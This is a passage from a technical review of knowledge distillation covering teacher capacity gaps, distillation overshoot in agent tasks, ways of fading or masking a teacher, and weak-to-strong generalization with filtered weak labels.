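Image classification provides a similar case, in which correct labels helped the student of a weak teacher much more than the student of a strong one. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Equally Critical*, trained students on teachers of different accuracies, using pictures from ten categories. With ordinary distillation, a teacher with 30% accuracy produced a student with 28.7% accuracy. When the student's final layer learned from the true labels instead, and only the rest of the network learned from the teacher, the student's accuracy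 rose to 41.6%. With a 90% accurate teacher, the same change raised the student's accuracy only from 89.5% to 90.4%.

Yang and colleagues also found that training on a teacher's probabilities sped up early learning, but students trained on true labels alone eventually overtook the distilled ones. The probabilities were more useful than the labels when there were few images, but less useful when there were many. This matches the result from language models that ordinary training outperforms distillation given enough data, at least when the distillation does not also use the labels.

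It is less clear whether more data also reduces the benefit of a mixture. Lu and Liu repeated part of their experiment at a weight of 0.2, with 300 billion tokens for both student and teacher, six times as many as before. The equal teacher's benefit fell from 1.0% to 0.2% on text like the training data and from 1.5% to 1.0% on the benchmarks. On other kinds of text it hardly changed, going from 3.0% to 2.8%.

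Another reason to be careful when applying the formula is that it relies on loss measured on text like the training data. In both studies, the teacher's loss predicted the student's result for pure distillation on such text, whatever the teacher's size. But Lu and Liu found that this rule failed on other kinds of text, where a small teacher with long training could be more useful than a larger one with a lower loss. The formula can therefore show a student crossing over on familiar text while the teacher is still helping it on other kinds.

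### When the teacher is too strong

A teacher can also be too strong for its student, a problem called the capacity gap. It appears in the fitted formula for small students with a lot of training. For a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 2.48 with a teacher whose own loss is 2.4, 2.45 with a teacher at 2.2, and 2.47 with a teacher at 2.0. Ordinary training gives 2.48. The strongest teacher is therefore worse than the middle one, but no worse than having no teacher.

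Busbridge and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which teacher and student can each represent only some components of the truth. Suppose there are 100 components, each with a strength of 1, and the squares of the strengths a teacher learns cannot add up to more than 25. A small teacher that can represent 25 components learns all of them exactly. A large teacher that can represent all 100 must divide the same total among them, so it learns each at a strength of 0.5. Its squared error is 25, compared with 75 for the small teacher.

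Suppose each teacher now has a student that can represent only the first 25 components. The small teacher's student copies them exactly and has an error of 75, while the large teacher's student copies them at half strength and has an error of 81.25. The large teacher gained accuracy on components its student cannot learn by losing accuracy on the ones its student can learn.

Real language models have no such simple limit, but small neural networks behaved similarly in a task that mixed easy and hard cases. A medium-sized student did best with a teacher of intermediate size. Giving a large teacher more training data could also make its student worse. The teacher's size alone therefore does not explain the effect, which depends on how much of the teacher's skill the student cannot learn.

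An earlier theory reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, proved a limit on the student's error for a class of simple models called kernel classifiers:

student error ≤ teacher error + mismatch with the teacher + complexity of the teacher's predictions + sampling error

The mismatch counts training examples on which the student does not clearly agree with the teacher. The complexity term grows with the square root of YᵀK⁻¹Y, where *Y* lists the teacher's predictions and *K* records how similar each pair of examples is to the student. This term is small when the teacher makes similar predictions for examples that are similar to the student. A more accurate teacher lowers the first term but can raise the others by making distinctions that the student can't easily reproduce.

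This helps explain why a teacher whose training stopped early can be better, since its predictions are simpler. For a weak student, the finished teacher's predictions were often as complex as the original labels, so they were no easier to learn. Harutyunyan and colleagues got better image classifiers by giving students the predictions of successive versions of the teacher, saved during its training, so that the targets became harder as the student improved.

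Lu and Liu's experiment seems to provide only weak evidence of a capacity gap. On the benchmarks, the strongest teacher gave a benefit of 2.8%, compared with 4.3% from a teacher of the student's own size with equally long training. That difference is only about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, and each figure is the best of six weights, which favours lucky results. When they chose a single weight for each teacher across all measures, the benefits were nearly equal, at 2.8% and 3.2%.

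The results on other kinds of text are more convincing. There, the benefit of the 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 8.9% when the teacher had trained on 100 billion tokens and fell to 7.2% at 300 billion. The strongest teacher was still far better than none. In both studies, the capacity gap is a reason to choose a different teacher but little reason to avoid distillation.

### Choosing answers that suit the student

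A strong teacher might also fail because more of its advantage lies in questions the student cannot answer. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) controlled for part of this by using only mathematics questions that all nine teachers had answered correctly. They trained students of three sizes on each teacher's written solutions. Teachers that scored higher on the tests still did not consistently produce better students. Because every answer was correct, the differences had to come from how the solutions were written.

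Their remedy is to choose among correct answers according to the student. For the mathematics tasks they collected solutions from 30 teachers and discarded the wrong ones. The student then reads each remaining solution, and a score estimates how large a change to the student that solution would require:

cost = (1 − λ) × a² × |u|² + λ × a × q × (u · v)

Here *a* and *q* are the student's average losses on the answer tokens and the question tokens, while *u* and *v* are the averages of its internal representations of those tokens, each scaled to length 1 before averaging. The number λ sets the balance between the two parts. An answer requires a larger update to the student if the student assigns its tokens low probability, and a larger one still if the tokens have similar representations, because the corrections then tend to add up in the same direction.

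For each question, the method sorts the answers by score, divides them into five groups and picks one at random from the lowest-scoring group. After a round of training, it scores the answers again because the student has changed. Always picking the lowest-scoring answer worked less well, probably because the scores are noisy. The scores gave rankings similar to those from the exact calculation, with average rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.84 for two students, and computing them required no trial training.

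Hu and colleagues compared this with seven other ways of choosing training answers. These are average scores over four mathematics tasks and two tests of following instructions:

| Student | Best of the other methods | Answers matched to the student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.0 | 24.2 |
| 3B | 49.1 | 52.4 |
| 7B | 56.8 | 60.3 |

For the instruction tests, all the candidate answers came from one model, so those results show the effect of choosing different answers, not different teachers. The comparison also didn't include a student trained only on the strongest teacher's answers or one trained without a teacher. It shows that some correct answers are better training data for a given student than others, but not at what point a teacher stops helping.

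The advantage of matching held up as the students grew, at 3.2 points for the smallest and 3.5 for the largest. On the easiest mathematics test it narrowed from 7.4 points to 2.5, but the largest student was already close to 90% on that test. Hu and colleagues caution that much larger students may respond differently.

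## What happens when a student overtakes its teacher during training?

In pretraining, a crossover appears when separately trained students of different sizes share one teacher. A single student can go through something similar in one run, starting far behind its teacher, passing it and then losing part of the lead. Zhong and colleagues call this pattern *distillation overshoot*. An example is the small model whose success at household tasks peaked well above its teacher's and then declined.

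Two small students, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, each learned from a much larger teacher in its own family. The students did chores in a text-based house (the ALFWorld benchmark), shopped online (WebShop) and did simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). The training was plain on-policy distillation, with no reward for completing a task.

| Student and tasks | Before training | Teacher | Student's peak | Student at the end |
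|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, household | 16.5% | 68.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemma, shopping | 27.3% | 38.0% | 44.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemma, science | 22.6% | 61.1% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Qwen, household | 11.6% | 80.0% | 86.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen, shopping | 7.9% | 34.1% | 44.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen, science | 6.1% | 42.4% | 44.4% | 41.3% |

In five of the six settings, the student passed its teacher and then declined. Choosing each peak by its test results slightly exaggerates these declines. In the sixth setting, the Gemma student on the science tasks never matched its teacher's score, and its own score did not fall.

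Reinforcement learning on task success alone, without a teacher, brought the Qwen student to 85.2%, 42.8% and 52.8% on the three benchmarks, above the distilled student's final score on each. But it took about four times the GPU hours, so this is not an equal-compute comparison.

### Why distillation suppresses correct choices

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If the student gives a token probability *p* and the teacher gives it *q*, the derivative of the distillation loss with respect to that token's logit is

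p − q

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative. Suppose the student gives the right action a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.3. The derivative is 0.5, so training lowers the action's logit. If the student gives it 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the derivative is −0.6, so training raises the logit. The update depends only on the difference between the two probabilities, so training pulls the student toward the teacher whether the student's departure was an improvement or a mistake.

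*RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its household experiments. A student holding a cooled tomato goes to the microwave, as the task requires, and succeeds. The teacher strongly disfavours going to the microwave, so distillation makes the student less likely to do it again.

The rule strictly applies to logits, and a token's probability also depends on the other tokens' logits. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01, and the teacher gives them 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30. The first token's logit falls slightly, but its probability rises because the second token's logit falls much faster. When the student gives a token a much higher probability than the teacher does, that probability usually falls along with the logit.

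### Repair and erosion

Even though distillation suppresses good choices from the start, the student can still improve because its gains on other choices can outweigh those losses. In one Qwen episode, the task was to heat an apple and put it on a side table. The student's probability of choosing "go to microwave" rose from 0.00009 to 0.87 by the fifteenth update. Meanwhile, its probability of choosing "heat apple", which it already got right, fell from 0.82 to 0.58 because the teacher gave that action only 0.076. The product of the student's two probabilities still rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5, and the student began to solve the task.

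Zhong and colleagues call the first change *repair* and the second *erosion*. Both were under way long before the student's overall score declined. The researchers looked at actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured in successful episodes at update 11. By update 15, 83% of these actions had lost at least half their probability, yet the student's success rate had risen from 52.1% to 86.1%.

Another way to measure the balance is to add up the increases and decreases in success on each of the 274 household test tasks. Between update 5 and its peak at update 15, the Qwen student gained the equivalent of 188.7 tasks and lost 7.3. After the peak it gained 85.7 and lost 100.7. Repair therefore continued throughout, and success fell by about 5 points after the peak because losses exceeded gains by the equivalent of 15 tasks.

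The student's lead over its teacher came mostly from tasks the teacher usually failed. At its peak, each student solved 57.4% of these tasks, while the teacher solved 16.0% in the Qwen pair and 4.7% in the Gemma pair. The later losses were also concentrated on tasks the teacher did poorly. Success dropped by 27.4 points for Qwen and 22.1 for Gemma on tasks the teacher never solved, but stayed close to its peak on tasks the teacher always solved.

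Changes in the probabilities of individual actions fit this account. In the five updates after the Qwen student's peak, the average probability of successful actions that the teacher supported rose from 0.80 to 0.89, while that of successful actions it strongly disfavoured fell from 0.36 to 0.12. The team also identified the action whose probability had fallen most in each of 25 tasks that this student solved at its peak but not at the end. The teacher disfavoured 92% of these actions. Picking the action that fell most guarantees a large fall, so the size of the fall alone is weak evidence. But the largest fall was typically 41-fold in these tasks, against 7-fold in tasks that the student could still do.

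### A model with two decisions

A small model shows how a student can pass its teacher while the imitation loss falls the whole time. An episode succeeds only if the student makes two decisions correctly, with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The teacher's probabilities are q₁ and q₂. Under distillation, each of the student's probabilities changes at the rate

λ × p × (1 − p) × (q − p)

where λ sets how fast that decision responds to training. Each probability moves steadily towards the teacher's and never crosses it.

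In this example, the teacher makes each of two decisions correctly 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.83 × 0.83 = 68.9% of episodes, like the Gemma teacher. The student starts out making one decision correctly 99% of the time and the other 10% of the time, so it succeeds in 9.9% of episodes. The student's weak decision responds 40 times as fast as its strong one (λ is 1 for the weak decision and 0.025 for the strong one).

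| Stage | Strong decision | Weak decision | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.9% |
| Peak | about 0.99 | about 0.83 | 82.0% |
| End | 0.83 | 0.83 | 68.9% |

For a time the student has both its own strength and the teacher's, but further imitation removes its own. Zhong and colleagues studied a student that starts below its teacher overall, but is better at one decision and worse at another. They proved that it always overshoots if λ₂q₂(1 − q₂) is greater than λ₁q₁(1 − q₁), meaning that the weak decision approaches the teacher's level faster than the strong one does. In this model, a student that starts no better than its teacher at either decision cannot overshoot.

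The two rates illustrate the effect and were not estimated from data. The model also assumes that the student has its advantage from the start, whereas the trained students acquired many of their useful departures from the teacher during training. In one set of Gemma runs, successful actions that the teacher disfavoured had a median probability of 0.002 before training. The model also omits the side effects of learning in a real network, where learning one decision changes others and can produce improvements on the teacher.

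Erosion may not be the only cause of a decline. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the student that can also see the reference solution. *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training with a frozen teacher of this kind first raised accuracy and then lowered it. The paper attributes the drop to gradual changes in the student's text, which made the teacher's predictions fit the student less and less. *Less is More* (2026) describes a related problem within a single answer. Late in a long answer, the teacher's scores depend more on how it would continue the student's text and less on how it would approach the original problem.

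On either account, a signal can get worse even if the teacher, working alone, would still outperform the student. But changing situations cannot explain all of the household results, because Zhong and colleagues repeatedly scored the same actions in the same situations, and the probabilities of those actions still fell.

### Measuring the crossover within a run

In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a teacher helped at several stages of training on the household tasks. They took eight versions of a 3-billion-parameter student, each more capable than the last, and trained each for another 15 updates, once with reinforcement learning alone and once with reinforcement learning plus distillation. The teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned the tasks through reinforcement learning.

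| Student's position before the 15 updates | Benefit of adding the teacher (points) |
|---|---|
| 41.3 points behind the teacher | +14.1 |
| 31.7 points behind | +6.0 |
| 19.0 points behind | +5.2 |
| 14.3 points behind | +3.4 |
| 9.6 points behind | +2.2 |
| 0.8 points ahead | −3.0 |
| 4.0 points ahead | −11.7 |
| 9.9 points ahead | −20.8 |

This is a crossover in the strict sense, and among the clearest available. Interpolating linearly between the fifth and sixth rows puts the crossover at the point where the student is still about 5 points behind the teacher, but eight comparisons on one benchmark are too few to locate it that precisely.

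The teacher helps early on because its probabilities provide a training signal even when the student fails every attempt at a task. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the student attempts each task eight times, and the update depends on which attempts did better than the others. Without the teacher, the student would learn nothing from a task if all eight attempts failed.

The loss weight again makes a large difference. Huang and colleagues also ran full training with the teacher's loss at a constant weight of 1, added to the reinforcement learning loss. The table gives average success on household, shopping and science tasks:

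| Training method | 1.5B teacher, 7B student | 1.5B teacher, 14B student | 3B teacher, 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 40.9% | 40.9% | 50.8% |
| Student, reward only | 53.0% | 61.9% | 53.0% |
| Student, reward and constant teacher | 39.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% |

With a constant teacher, every student finished within 2 points of its teacher's score. The larger student would have scored higher alone, so it lost more from training with the weaker teacher. The 14B student lost 21 points, and the 7B student lost 14.

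Yu and colleagues used a weight of 0.01, a hundredth as large, and got a different result. Their 3B student scored 75.0% on the household tasks with reward alone and 82.8% with a teacher that stayed throughout, even though the teacher scored only 79.7%. Their teacher was also different. It was a copy of the same model that had learned to use written tips about the tasks. Still, their own tests suggest that the weight explains the result. At 0.1 the student learned fastest at first but finished lower than at 0.01, as the averaging model would predict.

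### Stopping, fading and switching off

The simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak, but a developer has to recognise the peak without looking at the test results. Zhong and colleagues tried two rules that use only information from training. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the Qwen student scored 53.3% at the end of training and the Gemma student 56.0%. Stopping at the first dip in training success gave 54.8% for Qwen and 58.5% for Gemma, while stopping once the student had matched its teacher gave 53.2% and 56.9%. Both rules fell short of the best checkpoints, which scored 58.2% for Qwen and 60.3% for Gemma.

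Stopping also ends the student's learning. If the student has another signal, such as a reward for completing the task, a developer can instead remove the teacher and continue training.

Before language-model agents, research on image classification had already found that distillation helps a student early in training and holds it back later. *Channel Distillation* (Zhou, Zhuge and colleagues, 2020) cites this finding. It was hard to pick the right moment to stop distillation abruptly, so they gradually lowered the weight of one of their teacher losses. On a set of images with 100 categories, this cut the student's error from 19.49% to 18.63%, just below the teacher's 19.09%.

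Removing the teacher does not always help, however. The effect depends on whether the remaining training signal contains something the teacher lacks. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, tested two image classifiers as teachers. One had learned every training label correctly, and the other had fitted only half the data. Switching from the teacher to the true labels midway through training helped the student of the imperfect teacher but hurt the student of the perfect one. They suggest that the labels carried strictly less information than the perfect teacher's probabilities, because the probabilities gave the right category and also showed which others were similar.

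For language models, several methods lower the teacher's weight on a preset schedule. *ATOD* (2026) reports that a student with 0.6 billion parameters scored 82.8% on household tasks with the schedule and 75.8% without it. *SAF-OPD* (2026) raises the weight gradually before lowering it, because a strong teacher signal at the start can narrow the range of answers the student tries. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026), removing the teacher at step 200 gave a higher final reward than keeping it at a constant weight or fading it out over the whole run, so the student seems to need some time training on the reward alone.

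Huang and colleagues tied the weight to the student's progress instead:

teacher's weight = 1 − (student's recent success ÷ teacher's success)

With a teacher at 74%, a student at 37% gets a weight of 0.5. Once the student reaches 74%, the teacher is permanently removed. For the three pairs in the last table, this gave 64.8%, 66.3% and 64.7%, 4 to 12 points better than reward alone. The paper's version of ATOD's preset schedule gave 49.7%, 47.7% and 61.2%. For the 3B teacher and 7B student, the advantage over reward alone remained after counting the compute used to train and run the teacher. At equal compute, the student was still 13 to 18 points ahead on the training tasks.

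RetireOPD switches the teacher off when two conditions hold: the student has reached 90% of the teacher's success rate, and its probabilities have stopped moving closer to the teacher's. The second condition has a mathematical justification. Let *g* be the direction of change that raises the reward fastest, and *h* the direction that increases the discrepancy with the teacher fastest. Training with weight λ on the teacher moves the student along g − λh, so for small steps and without sampling noise,

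change in discrepancy = g·h − λ|h|²

change in reward = |g|² − λ(g·h)

If the discrepancy has stopped shrinking, the first line is zero or positive, so g·h is at least λ|h|². Unless the teacher's signal has vanished, g·h is then positive, so raising the reward moves the student away from its teacher. By the second line, the teacher is now slowing progress.

Yu and colleagues used this rule to retire the 3B student's teacher at step 60, and the student reached 93.8% on the household tasks. Other settings of the rule retired the teacher between steps 50 and 100 and gave 89.0% to 91.4%. There were 128 test tasks, so these scores differ by at most about six tasks, and the exact step may not matter much. The differences were larger when the student kept its teacher (82.8%) or never had one (75.0%). Bringing the teacher back at step 90 did not help.

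Another option is to keep the teacher's weight constant and reduce the share of tokens it supervises. *GIFT* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) compares the teacher's update with the reward's update at each token. As the share shrinks, the method first removes supervision from tokens where the two updates conflict, and keeps it longest on tokens where the teacher's update adds a new direction. Over three sets of competition mathematics problems, this scored 2.9 points higher on average than fading the weight, and 1.6 points higher than distilling first and using reinforcement learning afterwards. With an 8B student, the method scored 79.0%, compared with 77.2% for a version that chose tokens at random. Nearly all of that difference came from one of the three tests.

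Switching off a teacher once the student has overtaken it can also save training time. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (Li, Chai and Heide, 2026) uses weak teachers to speed up the training of stronger vision models. The students learn from true labels and, at first, from the teacher as well. The teacher's weight rises, holds and decays on a short schedule. It drops permanently to zero once the student has matched or beaten the teacher in two consecutive validations.

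A student trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, needed 19 passes through the data to reach 65% accuracy on its own. A teacher that was 70.7% accurate cut this to 4 passes, a 4.75-fold speed-up. This was the best of several results, and the same pair of models had only a 1.62-fold speed-up with a different training algorithm. The student's final accuracy was 77.1% with or without the teacher, so the teacher only made training faster.

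With a weaker teacher, the student took 37 passes to reach 65% accuracy, or 0.51 times the normal speed. The project page for *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* lists this teacher's accuracy as 61.4%. The student would have overtaken it well before reaching 65%, so much of the delay probably occurred while the student was still behind. A rule that ends the teacher's supervision only when the student overtakes it cannot prevent delay that occurs before then.

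### Can one stopping time serve all tasks?

Different skills peak at different times. The Gemma student's success rate on chores that involve examining an object under a lamp peaked at 74.2% at update 15 and ended at 28.0%. Cleaning chores peaked at update 25 and ended at 50.0%. Heating and cooling chores peaked at update 30 and did not decline. At the best single checkpoint, the lamp chores had already fallen to 62.4%, while the cooling chores were at 76.8% and would later reach 83.3%. Choosing the best of three reported checkpoints separately for each type of chore would raise the student's average only from 82.8% to about 85%.

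The timing also differs between benchmarks. Huang and colleagues tried lowering the teacher's weight to zero over 20, 40, 60 or 80 updates. Results were best with 20 updates on the household and science tasks, and with 40 on the shopping tasks. Some of this is noise, since the science score was 47% with 20 updates, 30% with 40 and 45% with 60. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the student stopped approaching its teacher between steps 50 and 90, depending on the model and the benchmark.

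A rule based on the student's progress can adjust to a new benchmark, but it still removes the teacher from every decision at once. When the student's average passes the teacher's, the student may still have much to learn about some tasks and already have become worse at others.

### Masking the teacher where the student succeeds

Zhong and colleagues therefore mask the teacher's signal on an action if the episode succeeded and the teacher gives that action a lower probability than the student does. Everywhere else, including all failed episodes, distillation continues as before. They also add a floor, an extra loss that raises a protected action's probability whenever it drops below 0.5.

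The floor is there because updates to other decisions can still lower the probability of a protected action. Without masking, the floor would have to work against the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives a good action a probability of 0.16. In a model with a single decision, the floor and the teacher balance where the student's probability p satisfies p² = 0.16, so p settles at 0.4. With the teacher masked, p rises to the floor at 0.5.

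The table gives final success on the household tasks:

| Version | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 80.7% | 73.7% |
| Floor only | 84.5% | 72.6% |
| Mask every action in a successful episode | 87.5% | 86.3% |
| Mask only successful actions the teacher disfavours | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| The same mask, plus the floor | 91.0% | 88.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from withholding the teacher's signal in successful episodes. Being selective about the actions within those episodes adds less than a point. The floor adds 2 to 3 points once the mask is in place, though its effect is less certain. The Qwen student scored 84.4% with the floor's weight halved, which is worse than its score with no floor.

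The full method scored higher than both the teacher and the best checkpoint of ordinary distillation on all six combinations of student and benchmark. Its average over the three benchmarks was 65.7% for Qwen and 66.2% for Gemma, about 12 and 10 points higher than ordinary distillation. Masking has one advantage in this comparison, because it uses information about which episodes succeeded and ordinary distillation does not. But that information alone does not explain the result. Training the Qwen student to imitate its own successful episodes, with the teacher still active everywhere, gave 84.4% on the household tasks, and reinforcement learning on the same success signal gave 85.2%.

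Masking is also the best evidence that erosion causes the decline, because it intervenes on the supposed cause. On tasks the teacher usually failed, the two students scored 30.9% and 38.8% with ordinary distillation, and 71.0% and 75.2% with the full method. They also did slightly better with the full method on tasks the teacher usually solved, scoring 95.9% and 95.2%.

The method depends on a reliable record of which episodes succeeded. It treats every action in a successful episode as worth keeping, including detours and lucky guesses. If the record is wrong, the method will protect mistakes too. Channel Distillation (2020) used the opposite test, applying one of its losses only where the teacher's answer was correct. That requires knowing the right answer for every example. Image labels provide this, but it is usually unavailable for long tasks with many acceptable routes.

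## How can a stronger model still learn from a weaker one?

Many tasks have no reliable record of success to train on, and the only labels come from a supervisor less capable than the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a strong model can learn from such labels. They wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. Nobody could test this directly yet, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

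### Three models and a ratio

The design uses three models. A small model, the weak supervisor, learns a task from correct answers and then labels new examples, making some mistakes. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels alone. A second copy of the larger model learns from correct answers, and its score serves as the student's ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

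performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

In one of the team's smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the two students had previously learned from unlabeled pictures.

| | Weaker student | Stronger student |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student's accuracy with AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
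| Ceiling, with correct labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Student's lead over AlexNet | 4.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Performance gap recovered | 58% | 42% |

The stronger student beat AlexNet by more but recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet and its own ceiling, because that ceiling was much higher. A falling share therefore doesn't mean the labels are becoming less useful.

A positive share also doesn't mean that the labels helped. The formula compares the student with its supervisor, but the crossover depends on how the student would have done without the labels. Suppose a supervisor scores 30%, the ceiling is 70%, and the student scores 42% after training on weak labels. The student has recovered 30% of the gap. But if the same model would have scored 50% without fine-tuning, training on the labels lowered its score by 8 points. On chess puzzles, some strong students with much weaker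 supervisors did score below the same models without fine-tuning.

### Recovery as the student grows

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. The tasks were answering 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred (reward modelling).

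| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on weak labels | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little |

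On chess puzzles, training through a series of intermediate models helped. The weak model's labels trained a somewhat larger model, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest student. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student instead of flattening out. The same method helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

The poor result on reward modelling is the most worrying, because developers use reward models to train assistants. Recovery on this task rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first trained on the text of the conversations, without seeing which answers people preferred. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so the gain is not just the result of an easier comparison. The extra training probably helped because it made the relevant features more prominent inside the student, and so easier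 to identify from a few noisy labels.

### Why a student corrects some errors and copies others

A pretrained student may already have most of the knowledge it needs. If so, the labels only have to show which task to perform, and a supervisor that is usually right can provide such labels. Consistent with this, the largest models did about as well on many of the language questions with five correct examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning.

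The supervisor's mistakes also have to be hard for the student to learn. Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students, even though the larger ones had more capacity to memorise them. A pretrained model seems to have difficulty fitting a smaller model's mistakes from limited data.

To test this, the team changed the kind of mistake while keeping the error rate the same. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor used only some of the student's own features, the student could reproduce the resulting errors exactly and barely improved on the supervisor. When the team put the wrong labels on the longest questions, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned a real weak model's errors. Length here is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it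 helps predict the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer.

In the most extreme test, each question came with a sentence giving the supervisor's answer. This made copying trivial, and the average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

Long training makes the student copy more of its supervisor's errors. When student and supervisor were far apart in ability, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment required correct answers. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels recovered 10 points less than stopping at the best moment.

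A student can become better at representing the truth even when it copies its supervisor's errors. Researchers used correct labels to train simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of strong models. The classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models that had first been fine-tuned on weak labels, while full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the activations, although the student's own answers were less accurate than the classifiers'.

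### Letting the student keep its own answers

If a strong student often knows better than its supervisor, training can let it disagree. The *confidence loss* replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 or 0, with the cut-off set so that half the examples in each batch count as 1. The weight on that answer, α, starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true, the student's answer is "true" and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. The supervisor's label alone would have pushed the student towards "false", but the mixed target keeps it close to its own answer.

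This raised the median gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student. Students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, and stopping training at the ideal point now gave only about 5 points more than using weak labels to decide when to stop. Small students did slightly worse than with plain training, perhaps because their own answers were less reliable.

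In terms of the averaging model, the weight on the supervisor's answers was only 0.25 for the largest students. The other 0.75 was on the student's own answers, so the loss also reinforces any mistake the student makes confidently. The cut-off is another limitation because it requires knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", which is easy for balanced yes-or-no questions but impractical for open-ended text.

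### Keeping only the labels likely to be right

Another approach is to discard doubtful labels before training. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but not once accuracy reached 70 to 80%.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses the supervisor's internal activations instead of its stated confidence. A small neural network takes the activations at the last token of each answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. It is trained on a dataset with known answers, then picks the most trustworthy labels on a dataset without known answers. In the table, "unfiltered" means the same number of weak labels chosen without the filter.

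| Task | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Unfiltered | Filtered | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen 0.6B → 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| General knowledge | OLMo 1B → 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen 1.7B → 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen 0.6B → 14B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
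| Chess puzzles | OLMo 1B → 13B | 28.5% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

On general knowledge, filtered weak labels were about as good as correct ones. Filtering made the biggest difference for the larger OLMo student, which gained almost nothing from unfiltered labels. In mathematics, unfiltered labels provided most of the gain, so filtering could add little. Filtering does not always close the gap, as the second chess row shows.

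In the fourth row, the student trained by a very weak supervisor outscores the one trained on correct labels, mostly because of which puzzles the filter chose. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The column for correct labels uses a different selection of puzzles. The filter tended to select easier puzzles, but training on equally easy puzzles chosen without the filter did not help the two largest students, so ease alone can't explain the advantage.

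A chain of students, in which each student supervised the next after being trained, did better still. The 14B model at the end of the chain solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the 0.6B model and 46.1% when it learned directly from an ordinary 8B model.

The filter needs labelled examples similar to the data it will filter. It worked across multiple-choice tests but became less reliable when the format changed, for instance to chess. Strict filtering can also discard most of the data. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the filter to keep the share of wrong labels below 10%, and only 16% of the labels passed.

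### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the most useful

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a less accurate weak supervisor can be the better choice, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 5, of which 4 comes from patterns the student cannot express. Another has a squared error of 3, all of it from patterns the student can learn. The student inherits an error of only 1 from the first supervisor, compared with 3 from the second.

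Data without correct answers cannot settle which supervisor is better. A version of Li and Cai's proof uses inputs made of three coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equal to +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student cannot see *v*, so it learns 2u + z. Now consider two possible truths:

| Truth | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Effect of training a student |
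|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | Worse than the supervisor |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | Better than the supervisor |

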